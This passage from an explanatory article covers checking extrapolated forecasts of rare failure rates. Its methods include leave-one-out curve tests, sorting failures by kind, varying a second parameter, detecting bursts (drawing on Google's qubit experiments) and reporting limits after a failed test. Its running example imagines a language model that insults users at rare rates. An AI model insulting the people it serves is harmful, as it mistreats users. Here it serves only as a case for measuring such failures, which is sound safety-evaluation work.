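Next, the tester can leave out the point with the lowest measured failure rate, fit the curve to the others and see how well it predicts the omitted rate. In the worked example with four measured settings, a straight line through the logarithms of the first three rates predicts 10 failures in 1,000 answers at the fourth, which matches the observed number. But a curve that flattens predicts 14 and one that steepens predicts 7, and both are also compatible with the observed 10, even though their forecasts for the target setting differ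 by a factor of more than 300. The test covers a threefold fall in the rate, while the forecast assumes that the curve holds for another 300-fold fall. The test is therefore good at rejecting a bad curve but provides little support for one that passes.

Reading the failures can reveal much smaller effects. The tester sorts them into kinds at each setting and checks whether the mix changes as failures become rarer. In the example of the two insults, suppose "buffoon" still appears once in 100,000 answers in a blend that insults the user once in 1,000. It raises the total rate by 1%, which is too little to see on a plot. But a tester who reads 100 of the insults has a 63% chance of finding at least one "buffoon", and reading 300 raises the chance to 95%. The tester can then forecast the two kinds separately and add the results.

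If 100 failures at a rate of one in 1,000 are all of the same kind, any other kind probably has a rate below about three in 100,000 at that setting. This limit is far stricter than the one the local slope gives, but the one-in-a-million flaw would still go unnoticed. Sorting failures by kind also doesn't work if two causes produce similar-looking answers.

Failures that stay rare when testers vary the first control parameter may become more common when they vary a second. In Google's case, adding random errors to the qubits revealed nothing about frequency shifts, so Kurilovich and colleagues shifted the frequencies on purpose. A shift of one megahertz raised the probability that a comparison signalled an error by 17%, but by only 2% after they changed the circuit to cancel the shift's effect. For a language model, the tester could repeat the forecast with an unsafe model trained in a different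 way. If this model often says "buffoon", the new forecast will be ten times as high as the first.

Two forecasts of the same rate can differ by chance. If each has a 95% interval that extends a factor of 2.6 in either direction, as in the worked example, they must differ by almost a factor of four before the tester can be confident that something is wrong. Agreement between them is reassuring only about causes that at least one of the parameters affects. If neither affects the one-in-a-million flaw, both forecasts will be a thousand times too low.

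Finally, the tester should check whether failures cluster in time. When failures are independent and rare, the variance of the hourly count is about equal to its mean. A much larger variance suggests bursts. *Iterative Decoding of Stabilizer Codes under Radiation-Induced Correlated Noise* (2026) points to a standard description of errors that come in bursts, the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which a system switches at random between a good state and a bad one. In Google's 2022 experiment, an extreme case, nearly all of the roughly 42 failures occurred in the 0.15% of trials around the burst. If the failures had been independent, those trials would have contained 0.06 of them on average.

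Clustering also makes the estimated rate less precise. One burst caused nearly all of the 42 failures, so another run of the same length could easily have produced a rate several times higher or lower. If the failures had been independent, the standard error would have been about 15% by the usual square-root rule.

Small bursts are easy to overlook. In two hours of data, Kurilovich and colleagues could see 18 bursts directly, but they found 101 with a *matched filter*, which searches for a sudden rise in errors followed by a decay of a chosen length. When they made the filter more sensitive, the share of false detections rose from about 2% to over 15%. They acknowledge that the filter may miss small bursts that last much longer or shorter than a millisecond.

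No analysis can find a burst of failures that did not happen during the test. A ten-minute test has only a 15% chance of including a burst that comes once an hour on average, however many answers the tester collects. For example, a language model's search tool might malfunction for an hour and cause false answers. A test that spreads 100,000 answers over a week is much more likely to catch this than one that collects them all in ten minutes. In either test, the timing of failures would not reveal a flaw such as the second insult, because it occurs independently in each answer.

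### What to report after a failed test

If a test shows a break, the tester should stop presenting the extrapolated rate as the forecast. The report should give the lowest rate measured, the range of settings over which the law held, and the test that showed the break. For the target setting, it can give an upper limit that does not depend on any curve. For example, after three million answers without a failure, the tester can report a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. The report can also include the curve's prediction of one in a billion if it explains why that figure is no longer credible.

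When sorting the failures reveals several kinds, the report should forecast the rate of each kind as well as the total. If one kind is too rare to fit a trend to, the total should include an upper limit on its rate, even if that limit is far larger than all the forecasts combined.

If failures came in bursts, a report should give the failure rate both with and without them, as Google's 2022 paper does. The rate with bursts is the one that matters for real use, unless someone has removed their cause. The report should also give the number of bursts next to the number of failures, so readers can judge how uncertain the rate is.

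When the grader is the problem, the report should state how many answers the grader flagged, how many of those a person confirmed as failures, and what share of real failures the grader probably missed. If there are nine confirmed failures in a million answers and the grader catches 90% of real failures, the best estimate is ten failures in a million.

The data that exposed the break cannot confirm a more flexible curve that passes through all the points, because the tester chose that curve to fit those points. Before using it for a forecast, the tester needs to check it against a new measurement at a lower rate than any so far, and should write down the curve's prediction before taking the measurement.
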